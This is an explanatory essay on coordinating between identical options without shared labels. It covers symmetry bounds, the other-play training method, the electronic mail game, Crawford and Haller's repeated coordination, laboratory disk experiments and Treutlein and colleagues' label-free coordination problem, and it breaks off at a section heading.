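Suppose Alice's partner, Bob, is rational, knows the payoffs, wants to match as much as she does and may even run the same program. Each pulls one lever, once, so neither can learn by watching the other. If the levers are identical and the players share no names for them, they still match only as often as two people who pull at random.

### The bound for identical levers

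Say there are *N* identical levers. Alice's program numbers them from 1 to *N* to refer to them, and Bob's program does the same. Neither program has any information about which lever to call number 1, so we can treat each numbering as a random shuffle, with every order equally likely and Bob's shuffle independent of Alice's.

Now let the two programs be arbitrary. Because all the levers pay the same, each program gets the same input however the shuffle came out, so its choice of number can't depend on the shuffle. Suppose Bob's program picks number 7. His number 7 is equally likely to be any of the *N* levers, even given which lever Alice pulled, so he pulls her lever with probability exactly 1/*N*.

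The proof holds however the programs choose, so no strategy can raise the probability of a match above 1/*N*. Running the same program with the same random seed doesn't help, because both copies return the same number, and that number usually refers to different levers. Two programs designed to avoid each other would also match with probability 1/*N*.

A signal that both players can see and that points at one lever would help. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* that players can match every time without favouring any option if they share a device that picks one of the matching outcomes at random.

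### The rule for unequal payoffs

Both players can see what each lever pays, so they can sort the levers into classes by payoff. If a class has *k* levers that each pay *r*, two players who both choose from it match with probability 1/*k* and earn *r*/*k* on average. Players who choose from different classes earn nothing.

Let *p*ⱼ be the probability that Alice chooses from class *j*, and *q*ⱼ the probability that Bob does. Their expected score is the sum of *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ*r*ⱼ/*k*ⱼ over all classes. The products *p*ⱼ*q*ⱼ add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed the largest *r*/*k*. The players reach that maximum when they both choose from the class with the largest *r*/*k*.

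In the ten-lever game, each of the nine levers with a reward of 1 has an expected value of 1/9, or about 0.11, while the tenth has an expected value of 0.9. The tenth would still be the better choice if its reward were 0.2. Tewolde and colleagues use a similar game with four colours, where red has a reward of 10 points and the other three have a reward of 12. Each of those three has an expected value of 4 points, compared with 10 for red.

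The rule identifies the best agreement, but that agreement isn't the only stable one. If Bob guesses among the nine levers, Alice can do no better than to guess among them too, so she needs some reason to expect that Bob follows the rule.

### Harsanyi and Selten's demand

Game theorists wanted solutions that ignore names long before anyone trained agents to play such games. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), Harsanyi and Selten proposed criteria that pick out one equilibrium as the solution of any game in which the players can't make binding agreements. They wanted the solution to depend only on the game's mathematical structure, so renaming the players or actions should change only the names in the solution.

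Suppose the levers are identical and a theory's choice can't depend on their names, yet it has both players pull lever 3 with higher probability than lever 5. Swapping the two names leaves the payoff table unchanged, so whichever lever is now called 3 must still get the higher probability. But because names don't matter, the higher probability must also stay with the original lever 3, which is now called 5. Both requirements can hold only if the two levers have equal probability, and the same is true of every other pair.

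Tewolde and colleagues use the definition of a symmetry from a 1951 paper by John Nash. A symmetry is a relabelling of actions that maps each player's actions to those of a single player, possibly a different one, and leaves the payoffs unchanged. In matching pennies, exchanging the players is not a symmetry by itself, because one wants to match and the other to mismatch. It becomes a symmetry if heads and tails are also swapped for one of them.

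### Other-play

Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a method for training agents, called other-play. It starts from a given set of symmetries, Φ. Each symmetry relabels the states, actions and observations without changing how the game assigns rewards, generates observations or moves from one state to the next. If a robot has to reach the middle of a room, for example, flipping the room left to right, top to bottom or both is a symmetry as long as the robot's moves are flipped too. In the ten-lever game, Φ contains all 362,880 reorderings of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, each of which leaves the tenth lever in place.

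Self-play maximises *J*(*π*¹, *π*²), the expected score of a pair of policies. Other-play maximises the average of *J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²)), where *φ* is a symmetry drawn at random from Φ and *φ*(*π*²) is the second player's policy after relabelling by *φ*. If both players always pull lever 3, a random *φ* moves the second player to each of the nine levers equally often, and the average is 1/9. If both always pull the tenth lever, every *φ* leaves the second player there, and the average is 0.9.

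Other-play trains agents with an ordinary learning algorithm but relabels the game at random, separately for each agent and each episode. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, these agents settled on the tenth lever and earned 0.9 both in training and when paired with agents from other runs.

But the objective has a second, lower peak. If each player pulls the tenth lever with probability *p* and otherwise one of the nine, the average payoff under other-play is 0.9*p*² + (1 − *p*)²/9. This falls as *p* increases from zero and rises only once *p* passes about 0.11. A learner that starts below that threshold and improves in small steps drifts towards the nine levers and ends up with an average payoff of about 0.11. Two players who start by pulling all ten levers equally often have *p* = 0.10, just below the threshold.

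Hu and colleagues also treated the choice of a learning rule as a game between the agents' designers. They claimed that when both designers choose other-play, neither can gain by switching, and no other stable pair of rules earns more. The proof resembles the one for identical levers. Without labels, a learning rule is as likely to produce any relabelled version of a policy as the policy itself, and other-play finds the policy that scores highest under this constraint. Treutlein and colleagues pointed out that the argument assumes the objective has a single best policy, which is true in the ten-lever game but not in every game.

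### Both players need the same symmetries

Other-play must be given the symmetries, and finding them can be hard. Tewolde and colleagues show that even for games written as payoff tables, finding them is in general as hard as finding the ways to rearrange a network's nodes without changing its connections. According to *Expected Return Symmetries*, the search can be infeasible in large games where each player sees only part of the situation.

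Coordination can fail if the designer misidentifies the game's symmetries. A designer who overlooks the symmetries among the nine levers is effectively using self-play, and the resulting agent may always pull lever 3. A designer who wrongly treats all ten levers as interchangeable prepares the agent for a partner who pulls at random, so the agent avoids the tenth lever, just as an agent with the uniform prior does. Either agent scores nothing with a partner who has the right symmetries and pulls the tenth lever. A designer also shouldn't pick symmetries to suit one game. A set that never moves lever 3 would make "both pull lever 3" look like the natural solution, but strangers have no reason to choose the same set.

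Suppose someone paints one of the nine levers red, and Alice can see the colour but Bob is colour-blind. Alice can now tell the red lever, which pays 1, from the other eight. The nine still look alike to Bob, so if he pulls one of them, it is the red one with probability 1/9. The paint therefore doesn't help them, and their best option is still for both to pull the tenth lever, for 0.9. If Alice wrongly assumes that Bob can see the colour, she pulls the red lever, he pulls the tenth, and they earn nothing.

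Now suppose that Bob can see the paint too, but neither knows that the other can. Each thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the other sees it, and expects a partner who can't see it to pull the tenth lever. If Bob pulls the red lever with probability *x* and otherwise pulls the tenth, Alice's expected payoff is *x* from red and 0.9(1 − *x*) from the tenth. Red is better only if *x* is above 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47. Alice thinks *x* is at most 0.3, so she pulls the tenth lever. Bob reasons the same way, so they earn 0.9 when they could have earned 1 by both pulling red.

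Telling each of them in private that the other can see the paint wouldn't change this. Alice would know that Bob sees the red lever, but she would think he gives her only a 30 per cent chance of seeing it. She would expect him to pull the tenth lever, so she would pull it too. A second round of private messages would move the same doubt up one level. But if someone says aloud in front of both that one lever is red, each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge, and it makes the red lever worth 1 to the pair.

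Work on zero-shot coordination normally assumes common knowledge of the whole game. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that designers who don't know each other would have to train their agents in identical simulators to meet this assumption. In their version of the lever game, there are three levers with randomly drawn payoffs, a mismatch costs 2 points, and each agent sees the payoffs with its own random errors. They trained agents by other-play with these errors, and the agents coordinated well when both had errors of the same typical size. When one agent's errors were typically smaller than its partner's, the pair did only as well as if both had the larger errors. Training with a range of error sizes removed this loss in a sixteen-round game but made little difference with a single pull, where the better-informed agent has no way to pass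 on what it knows. The method still requires common knowledge of how the errors arise, though this is less than common knowledge of the whole game.

Small errors about payoffs can also make unequal levers as hard to coordinate on as identical ones. If the three colours in Tewolde and colleagues' game pay 11.9, 12 and 12.1 instead of 12 each, the *r*/*k* rule recommends the one that pays 12.1. Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument by Eric van Damme that the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both players to pick red and get 10.

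### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that a long run of private confirmations need not be as good as an announcement.

Alice and Bob play one of two games, in which each chooses A or B. In the first, they get 2 points each if both choose A. In the second, they get 2 points each if both choose B. In either game, a player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4 points. All other scores are 0. The point values are illustrative. The first game has probability 0.51 and the second 0.49, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

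Only Alice learns which game they are playing. If it is the second, her computer automatically sends Bob a message, his computer confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent and chooses an action.

In the first game, Alice chooses A, because B can never do better. If Bob has received nothing, he thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that they are playing the first game and Alice is choosing A, so he also chooses A.

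Suppose Alice knows the game is the second and her computer has sent one message but received no reply. Either her message got lost or Bob's confirmation did. The first is more likely, at 50.25 per cent, because the confirmation could get lost only if her message had arrived. If her message got lost, Bob chooses A, so he chooses B with probability at most 49.75 per cent. Choosing B is worth the risk of losing 4 points only if Bob chooses B with probability above two thirds, so Alice chooses A.

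Next, suppose that Bob's computer has confirmed one message and received nothing more. Either his confirmation got lost, in which case Alice chooses A, or her next message did. The odds are the same as hers were, so he chooses A too. The same argument applies to any number of messages. An average of 99 messages arrive before one gets lost, yet in the second game both players choose A and earn nothing. With common knowledge, both could have chosen B and earned 2. A later paper, *Faulty Communication*, finds that the conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and with more than two players.

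In the lever game, where a mismatch carries no extra penalty, the outcome depends on how often messages get lost. Suppose that only Alice can see whether someone has painted a lever red, and that her computer's message tells Bob which one. If each message gets lost with probability *ε* and Alice has had no reply, she thinks Bob received her message with probability (1 − *ε*)/(2 − *ε*). This is above the 0.47 she needs to choose the red lever only if *ε* is below 0.1. If more than one message in ten gets lost, the chain of reasoning runs as before and both pull the tenth lever, however many confirmations arrive. If fewer get lost, the two can agree that Alice pulls the red lever whenever she sees one and Bob does whenever he hears of it. Near-common knowledge is then enough, because Alice needs slightly less than an even chance that Bob will also pull the red lever. In the electronic mail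 game she needs a chance above two thirds, and a missing reply always leaves her with less than an even chance that her last message arrived.

### Levers with names and positions

Real options are almost never indistinguishable. Levers on a wall differ in position, menu items come in an order, and streets have names. One could object that the bound describes a situation nobody encounters.

The rule for classes also covers partial labels, if *k* counts the levers that the players have no shared way to tell apart. Suppose identical levers stand in a row, and each player may be looking at it from the front or from behind without knowing which. With ten levers, one player's leftmost may be the other's rightmost, so they can match at most half the time. With nine levers, the middle one looks the same from both sides, so two players who both look for such a lever match every time.

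If the players share a full set of names, every lever is a class of its own, and the bound no longer prevents them from matching. However, with ten identical levers, they still have ten equally good agreements to choose from. Designers who can talk beforehand can agree to pull the lowest-numbered lever. Strangers have to rely on a focal point, an option that stands out to both, and what stands out depends on a background they share. Hu and colleagues deliberately exclude such cues from their setting.

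The theorem therefore still rules out any general method for picking the same lever from the rules and payoffs alone when the levers are truly interchangeable. If two programs from different companies pick the same one of ten supposedly identical options much more than a tenth of the time, they must share something else, such as the order in which they received the list.

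## Identical levers pulled repeatedly

Alice and Bob cannot tell identical levers apart on a single pull, but if they pull repeatedly and see each other's choices, they can use those choices to distinguish the levers. After one round, for example, both players may be able to recognise a lever as the one they both pulled or the only one neither pulled. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Crawford and Haller, 1990) works out how well two players with the same interests can do this way.

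They allow only attainable strategies, which meet two conditions. A player must treat levers alike until the history of play distinguishes them. Two players whose positions are indistinguishable must follow the same strategy, although each makes their own random choices. In the first round with *N* identical levers, a player following any attainable strategy therefore pulls each lever with probability 1/*N*. An optimal attainable strategy has the highest expected score of all attainable strategies.

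### Two, three and more levers

Suppose there are two levers, each match earns 1 point, and Alice and Bob mismatch in the first round. Each can now tell "the lever I pulled" from "the lever my partner pulled", but Alice's description of one lever is Bob's description of the other. Like the two copiers earlier, they match next only if one stays while the other switches, and nothing determines which of them should switch. If each stays with probability *q*, they match with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which peaks at one half when *q* = 1/2. If they mismatch again, they face the same problem in the next round.

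So they should use the rule that Norman's learners end up following: toss coins until they match, then keep pulling the same levers. The expected number of mismatches over *T* rounds is 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^*T*, or 1 − 2^−*T*, so they expect *T* − 1 + 2^−*T* matches. They could do better if something distinguished the players. For example, if both knew that Alice was older, the rule "the older stays and the younger switches" would end the search by the second round.

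With three levers, two players match in the first round with probability 1/3. If they don't, exactly one lever remains that neither has pulled, and both pull it from the second round on. They can miss only in the first round, with probability 2/3, so they expect *T* − 2/3 matches over *T* rounds.

Two players are less likely to match on the first pull with three identical levers than with two. In the second round, however, they match for certain with three levers and only three times in four with two. Three levers therefore produce more matches on average over two rounds, 1.33 compared with 1.25, and the lead grows to a third of a match in a long game. The third lever helps because, after a mismatch, both players can choose the one lever that neither of them pulled.

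| Identical levers | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.13 | 9.00 |
| Three | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 9.33 |
| Four | 0.25 | 0.88 | 1.69 | 8.50 |
| Five | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 8.67 |

Five levers overtake four for the same reason. After a mismatch on five levers, two have been pulled and three have not. If both players choose between the two, they match with probability 1/2 now and 3/4 by the next round. If they choose among the three, they match with probability 1/3 now but are certain to match by the next round, so the three are better when at least two rounds remain.

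Crawford and Haller found games in which optimal players sometimes choose a dominated action early on (one that is never better than some other action and sometimes worse), in the hope of creating a useful precedent. For example, suppose a dead lever, which never scores, is added to four identical live ones. If Alice pulls the dead lever while Bob pulls a live one, they score nothing, but Bob's lever is now the only live one pulled so far, and both can choose it next. In a long game, the pair expects 1.5 rounds without a score if there is no dead lever. If there is one, and each player pulls it with probability 0.27 until at least one of them has pulled a live lever, they expect about 1.37.

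### Why the best attainable strategy is an equilibrium

An optimal attainable strategy *s* is optimal only among strategies that respect the two conditions, but if Bob follows *s*, Alice can't gain by breaking them. Suppose that she could earn more by playing another strategy *d* while Bob plays *s*. If *d* singles out a lever that should look like the others, she would do just as well to choose at random among the relabelled versions of *d*, because *s* treats identical levers alike. We can therefore assume that *d* does too.

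Now let both players use *d* with a small probability *ε* and *s* otherwise. Writing *U*(*x*, *y*) for the expected score when one plays *x* and the other *y*, the pair expects

(1 − *ε*)² *U*(*s*, *s*) + 2*ε*(1 − *ε*) *U*(*d*, *s*) + *ε*² *U*(*d*, *d*).

When *ε* is small, the last term hardly matters, and the pair gains about 2*ε* times what Alice gained alone. The mixture is attainable and beats *s*, which contradicts the assumption that *s* was optimal. For instance, if there are two levers and each player stays with probability 0.6 after a mismatch, they match on the next round 48 per cent of the time. Alice could raise this to 60 per cent by always switching, and if both players lower their probability of staying to 0.59, they match 48.4 per cent of the time. At 0.5, neither player can improve the result alone.

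Crawford and Haller show that optimal play is also consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's strategy remains a best response after any history. But pulling levers at random forever is an equilibrium too, so each player still needs a reason to expect the other to follow the optimal rule.

### Whether people find the rule

To make options identical, an experimenter has to remove cues such as position. *Cognitive forward induction and coordination without common knowledge* (Blume and Gneezy, 2010) uses a disk divided into equal sectors. One person chooses a sector, and the experimenter marks it on the inside, out of sight. The experimenter then turns the disk and may flip it over before the other person chooses. Neither person can identify a sector as "the top one" or "the next one clockwise", but each sector keeps the same neighbours.

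If a disk has an odd number of sectors and two players choose different ones, exactly one sector is equally far from both choices. On a nine-sector disk, the seven remaining sectors form two arcs between the chosen ones, one with an odd number of sectors and one with an even number, and the equidistant sector is the middle of the odd arc. The optimal rule is to choose at random, then go to that sector after a mismatch, which gives *T* − 8/9 expected matches.

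In an earlier test, Blume and Gneezy showed people a nine-sector disk with two sectors marked, and nobody chose the middle sector of the odd arc. In *An Experimental Investigation of Optimal Learning in Coordination Games* (2000), they found that people learned optimally only when they limited both the information available and the mental effort required. People did not always use the best strategy, even when there was only one.

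A 2010 experiment used a disk of five sectors, two black and three white. Two players who both pick a black sector match only half the time. The white sector midway between the black ones is unique, so two players who both pick it always match. Each match paid 20 shekels, or about 5 dollars, and participants got no feedback between rounds.

When a single white sector separated the two black ones on one side, 11 of 30 people chose that sector when playing with a partner. To find out whether the others had failed to notice it or doubted that their partners would, Blume and Gneezy had another 30 people play against themselves, choosing twice with the disk turned in between. This time 17 chose it according to the paper's text, or 18 according to its raw data. When the black sectors were next to each other, which makes the unique sector harder to spot, 4 of 30 chose it with a partner and 8 of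 30 chose it alone. Many people therefore didn't find the rule, and some who did seem to have decided not to rely on it.

That caution can be correct. In a later session in San Diego, 18 of 80 people chose the unique sector and 56 chose black. Against this group, a player would match about 22 per cent of the time by picking the unique sector and 35 per cent by picking black. In the session where 11 of 30 chose the unique sector, it was the better choice, by 37 per cent to 20.

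Blume and Gneezy also gave one student in each pair a way to show that they had noticed the unique sector. That student could either take 6 dollars for each of them or play the disk game for 10 dollars each. Since black is worth at most 5 dollars on average, a student who gives up the 6 dollars should be aiming for the unique sector. When the partners knew about this choice, 45 of 77 picked the unique sector, compared with the 18 of 80 in the previous paragraph, who did not know that the other student had given anything up.

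Külpmann and Khantadze (2016), in *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment*, repeated the five-sector game and also asked participants to guess what others would choose when playing against themselves. About 76 per cent chose the unique sector, far more than in most of Blume and Gneezy's sessions. Another 9 per cent did not choose it because they doubted that others would see it, and a further 9 per cent because of higher-order doubts, such as whether the partner expected them to see it. This last group had the same difficulty as the players in the electronic mail game, but it affected the outcome much less.

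### Groups that learn only whether they succeeded

So far, each player has seen what the other pulled. Blume and Franco (2002), in *Learning from Failure*, consider an organisation whose members don't see one another's actions. Some combinations of actions succeed and the rest fail, but the members don't know which. After each attempt, they learn only whether the group succeeded. As before, members who can't be told apart must use the same strategy. Blume and Franco prove that optimal attainable strategies exist for any number of rounds, including infinitely many, and are equilibria.

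After a failure, a member can't tell whether to change their own action or keep it while others change theirs. Suppose three people have two buttons each, and one of the eight combinations works. If everyone switches buttons after each failure, the group alternates between two combinations and never tries the other six. If nobody switches, it keeps repeating the first. The members have to switch at random, so that some change while others don't, even though they will sometimes repeat a failed combination.

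In the cases that Blume and Franco solve exactly, the best available rule has members respond more slowly to failure when the group is larger, when success is rarer and when the future matters more. In a large group, a newcomer who switches actions after every failure could be a worse partner than one who often persists with an action that has not yet worked.

### Repeat or switch

The calculations for two levers assumed that players who have matched will go on matching. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, argue that rational players cannot be sure of this. After a match, both players can tell the two levers apart, because one is the lever they matched on. They can match forever either by repeating that lever or by alternating between the two. If Alice repeats and Bob alternates, they mismatch in the next round.

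This tie, which researchers later used to test training algorithms, involves more than two plans. With ten rounds left, each of the 1,024 possible sequences of levers gives ten matches if both players follow it. Further matches rule out some sequences but never determine what comes next. If the players have matched on the same lever five times, Bob's pulls fit both "always repeat" and "repeat five times, then switch". Goyal and Janssen compare this with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's version of the problem of induction, in which any finite set of observations fits endlessly many patterns that imply different futures.

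Goyal and Janssen argue, following the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, that the precedent set by the match does not by itself give Alice and Bob a reason to repeat it. Alice has reason to follow the precedent only if she expects Bob to, and the same is true of Bob. This holds even if both know that they matched last time and know that the other knows.

Goyal and Janssen think Crawford and Haller's result depends on an easily missed assumption, that the players use an optimal *pair* of strategies. They call such a pair collectively rational, and contrast this assumption with requiring each player separately to find a pair that would be best for both and do their own part in it. The two requirements are equivalent if only one pair is best, but if several are, each player may do their part in a different one. The difference is clearest when the players share names for all the levers. The collective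 assumption then implies that they match from the first round, although they have no way of knowing which lever to use.

Three identical levers are the exception, because the best pair of plans is unique. If the players match in the first round, the other two levers still look alike, so they have no agreed lever to switch to. If they mismatch and then meet on the third lever, they can tell the other two apart only as "mine" and "my partner's", which refer to different levers for each player. In both cases, repeating the match is the only plan that is sure to work. With four levers, there is a tie even before a match, because after a mismatch the players can do equally well by choosing between the two levers they pulled or between the two they didn't. Goyal and Janssen report that the best pair is not unique with two, four, or six or more levers, and that with five, uniqueness depends on how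 heavily the players discount the future.

Goyal and Janssen make the same objection to Bayesian learning. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires beliefs that don't rule out what actually happens, but a prior can give positive probability to only countably many strategies, and there are uncountably many. Suppose Bob always pulls B, and Alice believes that he will pull B some number of times and then A forever. If she thinks after every B that he is twice as likely to switch next time as to continue, she pulls A in every round and never matches him. No amount of evidence corrects her, because she gave "always B" no probability to begin with. Goyal and Janssen argue that to avoid such cases, players must already share a view of which strategies are normal, which is itself a convention. Even players who meet the theorem's condition may end up alternating between levers, or pulling at random, since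 both are equilibria of the repeated game. They conclude that explaining how some conventions arise requires taking others as given.

### Three replies

The argument that players should repeat because repeating is simpler than alternating, or than any longer schedule, assumes that they share a language. Which rule is simpler depends on the language used to describe it. Goyal and Janssen imagine that Alice calls the levers "top" and "bottom", while Bob uses "tottom" for the lever that is the top one until a certain round and the bottom one afterwards. After that round, Alice keeps pulling top and Bob keeps pulling tottom, so they mismatch, and each accuses the other of having changed. Nobody talks like Bob, which is a fair objection where people are concerned, but it relies on people describing the world in similar ways.

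Another reply is that precedent is salient. Crawford and Haller's players use precedents as focal points to reach coordination and maintain it. They don't need a shared vocabulary, but they do need to find the same thing salient, and people don't always expect repetition. If two friends went to one friend's favourite restaurant last week, both may expect to go to the other's favourite this week.

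The third reply changes the question each player asks. The economist Robert Sugden has suggested that players in a coordination game should see themselves as a team, and that each should ask which plan would be best for the team and do their part in it. Team reasoning explains why two players with three levers should both pull the untouched one. But it assumes that the partner also reasons as a team member, and it gives no way to choose between plans that are equally good for the team, such as repeating and alternating after a match on two levers.

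Goyal and Janssen are right that none of these replies derives coordination from rationality alone, but coordination can require quite little shared background. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Bob always repeats a match and a 40 per cent chance that he tosses a coin every round. She then does better by repeating, and if they match in the next five rounds, her confidence that he is a repeater rises to 98 per cent. Goyal and Janssen would point out that her prior excludes "repeat five times, then switch". And if Bob instead gives a 60 per cent chance to Alice alternating, he will switch after their first match while she repeats, and they will fail to coordinate in the next round.

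## The two-round lever game and the label-free formalism

After a match on one of two levers, Alice and Bob can keep matching either by repeating that lever or by switching to the other, and Goyal and Janssen saw no reason in the game itself to prefer either. Treutlein and colleagues found the same tie when artificial agents are trained. They used it to show that other-play, which trains each agent to do well with a randomly relabelled partner, does not solve the problem Hu and colleagues designed it for, and they concluded that the problem was badly posed.

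### Relabelled copies of a game

Hu and colleagues gave only an informal description of their designers, who share a learning method but no names for the parts of the game. Treutlein and colleagues made the description precise using isomorphic games. Two games are isomorphic if renaming the players, states, actions and observations of one gives the other, with every probability and reward unchanged.

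In the two-round lever game, Alice and Bob each pull one of two levers, see which lever the other pulled, and pull again. In each round they score 1 for a match and lose 1 for a mismatch. If we swap the names of Bob's levers, his lever 1 becomes the one Alice calls lever 2, so the pairs that score 1 are (1, 2) and (2, 1). The policy "both pull lever 1" then becomes "Alice pulls 1 and Bob pulls 2" and scores the same as before. If all names are numbers starting from 1, the game has eight different copies, because the pairs that score 1 can have equal or unequal numbers and each player's observation of the other's pull can be numbered in two ways.

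The label-free coordination game is played by the designers, one for each agent. A designer's strategy is a learning algorithm, which takes the description of a game and returns a joint policy, possibly a different one on each run. The game has four steps:

1. Each designer receives a randomly chosen copy of the original game, independently of the others.
2. Each runs their algorithm on that copy and obtains policies for both Alice and Bob.
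3. A randomly chosen valid translation puts each joint policy back into the original names.
4. Alice's policy from one designer plays with Bob's policy from the other, and both designers receive the team's score.

The label-free coordination problem is to find the learning algorithm that scores highest when every designer uses it. The full definition averages scores over a set of games because the designers want a general method, but the analysis can take one game at a time.

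Because the names are random, a policy that favours one of two symmetric options in effect chooses between them at random. Agents that always open with lever 1 do as well as agents that always open with lever 2, as long as the rest of their rule is the same. Two policies are incompatible only if they differ in a way that renaming can't remove.

### Two best policies that clash

The two-round game has four symmetries, because the levers can be swapped or not and the players can be swapped or not. Hu and colleagues' version of other-play left out swapping players, which Treutlein and colleagues added. Under a policy that respects all four symmetries, each player has to choose the first lever by coin toss. If the players match, they can match again for certain. If they don't, the best they can do is toss coins again, as in Crawford and Haller's game with two levers. That gives an average payoff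 of 0 in the second round. The best possible average for the whole game is therefore ½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = 0.5.

Two policies reach this average. Both choose a lever by coin toss in the first round and again after a mismatch, but after a match one policy repeats its lever and the other switches. If Alice follows one policy and Bob the other, they always mismatch after a match, and they average ½ × (1 − 1) + ½ × (−1 + 0) = −0.5.

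| | Bob repeats after a match | Bob switches after a match |
|---|---|---|
| Alice repeats after a match | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Alice switches after a match | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose both designers use an algorithm that learns to repeat with probability *a* and otherwise learns to switch. Their agents earn ½(2*a* − 1)² on average, which is 0 when *a* is one half and 0.32 when it is 0.9. Only an algorithm that always learns the same rule earns 0.5. Hu and colleagues' argument for other-play fails here because two policies maximize the other-play objective. An algorithm that learns each of them some of the time meets the definition of other-play but is not optimal in the label-free problem.

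The designers can't solve this by sharing a random seed, because they train on differently named copies of the game. Their data therefore differ, which Treutlein and colleagues expect to have much the same effect as changing the seed. An algorithm that always repeats on one copy and always switches on another also doesn't solve the problem.

Other-play misses the clash because its symmetries rename the levers for the whole game. Swapping the two levers leaves "repeat" unchanged. Turning it into "switch" would require swapping the names between the rounds. Harsanyi and Selten's theory allows this because it treats each decision as if a separate agent made it and lets each agent's options be renamed independently. But then nothing the players do in the first round can help them in the second, so they toss coins in both rounds and score 0 on average.

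The loss is larger with ten levers. Players who pull at random in both rounds average −1.6. Under other-play's best policy, players repeat after a match and otherwise choose at random between the two levers they have pulled, and they average −0.7. Repeating and switching don't tie after a match here, because the nine other levers look alike and the players can't coordinate on which one to switch to. A third round brings the tie back. If the players miss and then match on one of the two levers they pulled first, both can identify the other of those two, so they can either repeat or switch to it. Treutlein and colleagues ask whether some notion of symmetry between these extremes would remove the ties and still let players use their shared history.

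### Breaking ties with a shared function

Their fix is a tie-breaking function, which gives every policy a number that must differ between policies that clash and be the same for policies that differ only in their names. In other-play with tie-breaking, a designer picks the highest-numbered of the policies that are best under other-play. One such function measures how strongly actions in successive rounds are correlated, which favours repeating an action.

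Treutlein and colleagues prove that this method is optimal in the label-free problem. A designer whose algorithm gives varying results is in effect using a single randomised policy, and because names are assigned at random, that policy treats symmetric options alike. No such policy can beat the best other-play score, so no shared algorithm can either. Designers reach that score if they break ties in the same way. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that it is an equilibrium for all designers to use the method, with an argument similar to Crawford and Haller's for attainable strategies.

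In practice, the researchers used a neural network with random weights as the tie-breaking function and called its outputs hash values. A designer trains several policies with other-play, records many games played with each, and numbers the levers in each record by order of appearance. A match followed by a repeat becomes 0, 0, 0, 0, and a match followed by a switch becomes 0, 0, 1, 1. The network turns each record into a number, and the policy's score is the average over 2,048 games. These scores are arbitrary, and the method works only because all the designers use the same network.

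The experiment used 320 policies trained by other-play, in ten groups of 32, each representing one designer. In the two-round game, 51 per cent of the policies repeated after a match and 49 per cent switched. The table shows the average cross-play score as each designer chose from more policies, averaged over 20 different hash networks. The second row is for a three-round game in which the best possible average is 2.

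| Policies each designer chose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round game | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asymmetric game | 0.90 | 1.23 | 1.75 | 1.90 | 1.96 | 1.97 |

A designer with one policy has nothing to choose from, so the method is plain other-play. The chance that none of a designer's *k* policies follows the favoured rule is about 1 in 2^*k*, which is why the two-round scores rise so fast. But only 4 of the 20 networks favoured repeating. The other 16 made the agents switch levers after every successful first round. Agents from designers with the same network coordinated perfectly on this rule, but an outsider who expected them to repeat would have failed to match them every time.

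### An optimum that nobody finds sensible

The asymmetric game has three levers and three rounds. In the first two rounds, the players score 1 if they match on lever 1 or lever 2, and lose 1 otherwise. In the last round, Alice earns the team a point by pulling lever 3, whatever Bob does. Her extra task has no effect on the earlier rounds, but the two players are no longer interchangeable.

As a result, the players can be certain of recovering from a miss if Bob switches and Alice stays, or if Alice switches and Bob stays. Either rule can be combined with both players repeating or both switching after a match, which gives four best policies. Two players using the same one of these policies average 2 points, scoring 3 if they match in the first round and 1 if they don't. Players who disagree only about who should switch after a miss average 1, as do players who disagree only about what to do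 after a match. Players who disagree about both average 0.

Treutlein and colleagues regard the choice of who switches as arbitrary. They would prefer a policy that repeats after a match and tosses coins after a miss, as in the two-round game. That policy averages 1.5, so other-play never learns it and no tie-breaking function can select it. No optimal solution to the label-free problem can learn it either.

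The choice of who switches may not be arbitrary, because it seems natural for the player with the extra job to stay put. Bob switched in about 60 per cent of the trained policies, which is some support for this but falls well short of agreement. If each designer picked the switching player at random and both agents repeated after a match, they would average 2 half the time and 1 half the time, for the same 1.5 that the coin-tossers get. An agreement about who switches is therefore worth half a point, and under the formalism strangers should be able to earn that half point.

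### Agreeing on ideas but not on implementation

Treutlein and colleagues conclude from these two games that the best solution to the label-free problem is an arbitrary tie-break, and that a shared tie-break is the kind of prior agreement zero-shot coordination was meant to exclude. Designers may share a random network, which has the same effect as the forbidden agreement to "always pull lever 3". The researchers accept that tie-breaking can be reasonable if a central authority recommends the same tie-breaking function to everyone, or if all designers have the same natural bias, such as a preference for simple policies.

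They propose a revised problem in which designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning algorithm but not on random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes their own program and trains an agent on a game drawn at random, so the agreed ideas have to work across many games.

The researchers offer this only as an informal starting point, because they have no precise way to tell an idea from an implementation detail. Description length doesn't distinguish the two. "Prefer policies whose actions are more correlated over time" sounds like an idea and leads to repeating, but "prefer policies whose actions are less correlated" is just as short and leads to switching. "Use seed 0" is shorter than either. Generality doesn't distinguish them either, since the random hash network applies to every game.

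A natural way to formalise the revised problem would be to score an idea by the average cross-play between programs that different people write to carry it out. This requires a probability for each program. In the two-round game, other-play would score close to 0.5 if nearly everyone who implements it happens to produce agents that repeat, but 0 if half of them produce agents that switch. Choosing the probabilities therefore amounts to deciding what counts as part of an idea and what counts as a detail.

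### Symmetries of the score

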